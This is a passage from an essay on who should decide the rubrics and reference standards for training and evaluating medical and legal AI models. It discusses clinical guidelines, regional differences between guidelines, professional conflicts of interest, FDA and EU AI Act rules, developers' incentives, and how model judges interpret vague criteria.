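Guidelines may also change physicians' rubrics less than the proposal suggests. Kaul and Khurshid estimate that a guideline or similar document already directly supports about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional. They contrast this with studies in which doctors' care followed guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time, and suspect that experts fall back on official documents when they grade. The two figures measure different things, since a criterion can match a guideline that doctors often fail to follow for lack of time. But if their suspicion is right, developers who pay for practical judgment are partly getting what is already in the guidelines.

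#### Where no guideline gives an answer

Guidelines seldom cover patients who have five diseases or can't afford the recommended drug. *GAPS* generates criteria from guidelines automatically. Where the guidelines have gaps, its program may accept evidence from a broader group of patients or about a related treatment, and it labels the result as low-certainty if the evidence is still thin. Evidence about 50-year-olds might then determine the reference answer for an 87-year-old. It is often reasonable to apply evidence this way, but the program is making a clinical judgment when it does.

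#### Where guidelines differ

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) collects 3,418 guideline documents from nine countries and regions and from international organizations. The list of medical specialties also varies by country, with 24 in the US, about 34 in Germany and 84 in the UK's National Health Service, so it isn't always clear which professional body should set the standard for a given condition.

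The most detailed evidence on these differences comes from *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a Google study by Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026). They used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors with separate US and international editions. For 82 topics, they wrote 731 patient cases for which the editions recommend different care, for example because they use different diagnostic thresholds or prefer different drugs. Seven Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions. On international cases, the models might use British terms while applying American criteria.

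Giving the models the correct regional edition roughly halved the gap, to 5.4 points. Models can therefore follow a local standard, though imperfectly, when given one. During training, the developer has to decide which country's guidelines to reward, or whether to reward an answer that asks where the patient lives.

Medical advice also changes quickly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ's editors revised 283 US topics and changed the clinical substance of 140, about 40% of the 354 US topics in the study. When the researchers gave models the outdated edition, they did worse than with no guideline. A versioned reward would need updating just as often.

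#### Does following a guideline make an answer right?

Kaul and Khurshid point out that guidelines aren't legally binding in the US. Following one can help a doctor defend against a malpractice claim, but departing from one isn't malpractice in itself. They worry that answers based on guidelines may be merely defensible, and want developers to train and test models on what happened to real patients.

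Outcomes are a useful check because no profession controls whether a patient survives, but someone still needs the authority to decide whether six more months of life count for more than fewer side effects. Outcomes also arrive late, and in law they can mislead, since a client may win despite bad advice.

### When a profession protects its market

A professional body can have a financial interest in its own standard. The best-known US ruling on this is the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission*. The board regulated dentistry for the state. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists, one was a dental hygienist, and one represented consumers.

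Around 2003, people without dental licences began offering teeth whitening at lower prices than dentists. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 official letters telling these providers to stop, and they left the market. State law didn't specify whether whitening counted as dentistry. Eight of the ten dentists who served on the board in that period earned substantial fees from whitening.

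State bodies are often immune from antitrust law, and the board claimed that immunity, but the court rejected the claim by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people active in the profession it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not work in that market. The majority observed that ethical standards and commercial motives can blend so that even the professionals find it hard to tell them apart. The dissenters thought a state agency should count as the state, whoever sits on it.

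The ruling doesn't cover AI rubrics, but the same conflict could easily arise there. Suppose a bar association writes a rubric for tenants' questions and gives 10 of its 18 points for advising the tenant to hire a lawyer. Some tenants do need one, but the criterion also brings lawyers business, and a model trained on it would learn to refer even tenants whose problem a short letter could solve. The association might sincerely believe it was protecting tenants. A reviewer who doesn't practise law could ask whether tenants who handle such cases themselves come to harm, and would need the power to change the weight if they don't.

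Adding a few members of the public to a board may not change much. North Carolina's board already had a consumer member, who had one vote in eight. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, found that state laws require a majority of active professionals on 85% of US licensing boards. Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, compared US medical boards from 1993 to 2003. They found no sign that public oversight affected how often boards disciplined doctors, but that boards with more staff disciplined them more often. Discipline is different from writing standards, and more discipline isn't always better. Still, the result suggests that lay members need their own staff and information, and probably more than a token share of the votes.

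### The firm that has to answer for the advice

A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters may face a lawsuit if one leaves out a drug. That gives it a strong claim to decide which letters the model may draft and how well the model must do before anyone relies on it. The hospital also knows things that a developer doesn't, such as which tests its laboratory can run overnight. A law firm can argue that its partners should decide when a draft is good enough because they sign the advice.

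A firm's claim to authority over the standard is strongest when the standard applies only inside the firm. A hospital's responsibility for its patients gives it no authority over a model that thousands of other organizations use, and two hospitals may want opposite things. As OpenAI's fine-tuning service closes, more firms will be able to refuse a model that falls short of their pass mark but will have no control over what it learned.

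Legal responsibility can also distort the standard. A firm wants answers it can defend in court, which may mean more tests and warnings than a patient would choose. The asymmetry that Kaul and Khurshid describe adds to the distortion, because following a guideline offers some legal protection even when a different treatment would suit the patient better.

The client who pays may not be the person who lives with the result. A landlord's lawyers and a tenant's lawyers could each write an excellent rubric for eviction letters, yet weight delay in nearly opposite ways. A developer's contract may also make a hospital responsible for every error, but the developer would still seem to have a duty to get the criteria right. Responsibility is a better basis for authority when the responsible party has some control over the risk.

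### The people who live with the result

Patients and clients can claim a say because they bear the consequences. The *Montgomery* ruling supports part of that claim by making a patient's view of a risk relevant to what a doctor must disclose. Their claim is strongest on how grading should weigh one risk against another and on which tasks to include. When tasks are chosen, they can point out problems of theirs that developers have overlooked.

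HealthBench shows why the choice of tasks matters. Mutisya and colleagues criticize its sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases and its mismatches with regional guidelines, problems they consider worse for low- and middle-income countries. Zheng and colleagues note that it was written in English and doesn't specifically cover Chinese guidelines. A patient in Nairobi doesn't need medical training to say that a benchmark with little about her illness is a poor test of a chatbot she uses. She could make the same criticism of a set of training tasks.

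But being affected by a model doesn't make anyone an expert on drug doses, or settle disputes between the people affected. A tenant wants more time in her flat, her landlord wants it back, and the family next on the waiting list wants to move in. All three are affected by how a model advises the tenant, but in law an adviser owes loyalty to the client. Giving all three an equal say in the rubric might train a worse adviser.

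Somebody also has to speak for a group as large as "patients". A charity may represent people with one disease well but know little about those who have two other diseases as well. Some charities receive money from drug companies, so a developer would have to check patient groups, as well as professionals, for conflicts of interest.

### Regulators and the public

A public authority can claim to act for people who disagree with one another. It can apply the same rule to every developer, require a company to hand over records, and answer to voters or courts for what it does. Such a body comes closest to having the kind of authority Estlund accepts, if its procedure is open and tends to produce good decisions. It is well suited to setting pass marks and rules for revision, much as courts and boards set pass marks for licensing exams after panels advise them.

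The public could also decide directly, for instance through a vote or a randomly chosen panel. The strongest argument for this is that some questions, such as how cautious a free medical chatbot should be, affect everyone, and no profession has sole authority over them. The main objection is that most people know too little to judge individual answers, as Estlund himself concedes about medical decisions. A public panel makes more sense for general questions like the chatbot's caution than for thousands of separate criteria.

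Regulators often lack detailed knowledge too, and their documents can make poor reference answers. Kaul and Khurshid describe a young woman whose pancreatitis cleared up after her doctors tried ivacaftor, a drug approved for cystic fibrosis. Her genetic tests had provided weak evidence that it might help. The researchers wrote a multiple-choice question about her and ran it through two automated checks modelled on those of a public benchmark, using the drug's official US label as the source. A Gemini model approved "ineffective" as the correct answer. Drug labels govern how companies may market a drug and don't cover unapproved uses, which are common in medicine. Pharmacists also review the benchmark's own questions, and they might have caught the error.

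#### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that makers intend for diagnosing or treating disease. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks makers to explain how they established the reference standard for testing and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the standard, the maker should describe the grading instructions, how it combined the clinicians' judgments and how much the clinicians disagreed. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it risks delay.

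A maker can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for later changes to a device, including how it will retrain and retest the model. That deals with part of the sixth decision, because the maker must say in advance what it may change without a new application.

The FDA therefore examines how companies set reference standards, but it doesn't choose the experts or set a minimum level of agreement among them. Its review also depends on what a product is for, so it usually won't review a general chatbot that the developer doesn't offer as a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

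#### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, though these duties don't apply yet. Once they do, providers of these systems will have to manage how they collect and label data, look for biases, and make the data representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". They will have to consider where and in what setting people will use the system, which bears directly on the choice between national guidelines. They will also have to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and suited to its purpose.

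The provider still writes the labels and picks the thresholds. As adopted, the Act treats systems that help judges interpret the law and many AI medical devices as high-risk, but it doesn't list chatbots that advise tenants.

Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Their technical documentation must cover their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize for, which seems to include a reward rubric. The EU's AI Office can ask to see the documentation, but the public doesn't get to see it, and the Act doesn't require companies to involve doctors, patients or any other outsiders in writing the rubric.

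### The company that owns the model

Developers make all six decisions unless they let others make some of them. Their best argument for this authority is practical. They pay for the training and can see how a model responds to a criterion, so they can correct a faulty one within days, while a guideline committee may take years. They may also be legally responsible for some of the harm their models cause. And customers who dislike one developer's standards can choose another's model, at least in principle.

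That last point depends on customers being able to tell the standards apart. They can compare prices and speed, but they generally can't see training rubrics. Owning a model gives a developer the right to decide what to build, but it doesn't settle whose idea of good medical or legal advice the model should follow. Similarly, a company that owns a hospital can decide whether to open a heart clinic, but owning the hospital doesn't make the company right about what dose is safe.

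Developers also gain from high scores. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski calls benchmarks the "currency" of AI products and asks whether people would have dismissed the exam behind one widely shared result if the score had been bad. A company that controls the standard can raise its score by improving the model or by choosing criteria that the model already meets. It can do the second without dishonesty, for example by dropping tasks because graders disagree on them, if those happen to be tasks its model does badly on.

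The Google study of BMJ's recommendations shows how such a conflict can arise in careful research. Gemini models extracted the criteria, wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers. By this standard, nine primary care physicians gave acceptable plans for 50.5% of 200 cases on their own and for 70.0% after seeing a Gemini model's recommendation. BMJ, an outside publisher, wrote the underlying medical advice, which limits Google's influence. Physicians' ratings also matched the Gemini grader's exactly on 89% of the cases, but the researchers had used the same 200 cases to adjust the grader's instructions. More than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care, and doctors tend to write shorter notes than models. A grader from another company, tested on new cases, would make the result more convincing.

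### Who decides what a vague criterion means?

Even if everyone agreed on who should write a rubric, the grader would still have to interpret it. One criterion in *Health-SCORE* (2026), a set of general rubrics for training models on medical tasks, requires a response "according to the latest clinical guidelines related to the condition" but doesn't specify whose guidelines. If a model judge uses American guidelines to grade a question from a patient in England, its grading has in effect set the standard without input from any doctor, patient or regulator.

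Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that ambiguity collapse happens whenever a model processes a term with several legitimate meanings and settles on one. They distinguish ambiguity, where a word such as "harmful" could refer to different kinds of harm, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but its boundary isn't. A longer definition can remove ambiguity but seldom removes vagueness, because some cases will always fall near the boundary.

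One example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is a US insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". A judge asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning and got the answer yes, though other wordings of the question led to the opposite answer. Judges normally compare possible meanings and give public reasons that a higher court can reject, whereas ChatGPT presented one meaning as fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the same problem in OpenAI's rubric for political bias, which relies on a grading model to interpret phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints". They argue that the power to settle meanings thereby shifts to the companies that design the models, and away from people who must justify their decisions.

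Human graders also interpret vague criteria, as did the psychiatrist who wanted every response to state that it came from an AI. Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer that human institutions usually have named decision-makers and a way to appeal. That is true of courts, but hardly of an anonymous contractor grading answers under a non-disclosure agreement. In AI training, the lack of an appeal seems to matter more than whether the grader is a person. A model judge adds scale, because its single interpretation of the criteria shapes the trained model's answers to all users.

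Better agreement between judges wouldn't solve this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a study in which several model judges disagreed about "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. They would have found full agreement more troubling, because it would have hidden that reasonable people can read the phrase differently. On the Thai bar exam answers, for example, the models' agreement made one examiner's stricter reading of the rules look like an error.

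Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest several remedies, one of which would be easy to use in training. A developer can give the judge the same criterion in several wordings and see whether its verdict changes. If a response passes under three wordings and fails under two, the developer sends it to the people responsible for the criterion. Those people should also see a sample of the verdicts that never changed, because a judge might apply American guidelines under all five wordings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest having the judge compare new answers with a set of decided examples, much as courts use precedents. The examples would show more clearly than a definition where the people responsible for the criterion draw the line, and a patient group or a medical society could object to a particular example.
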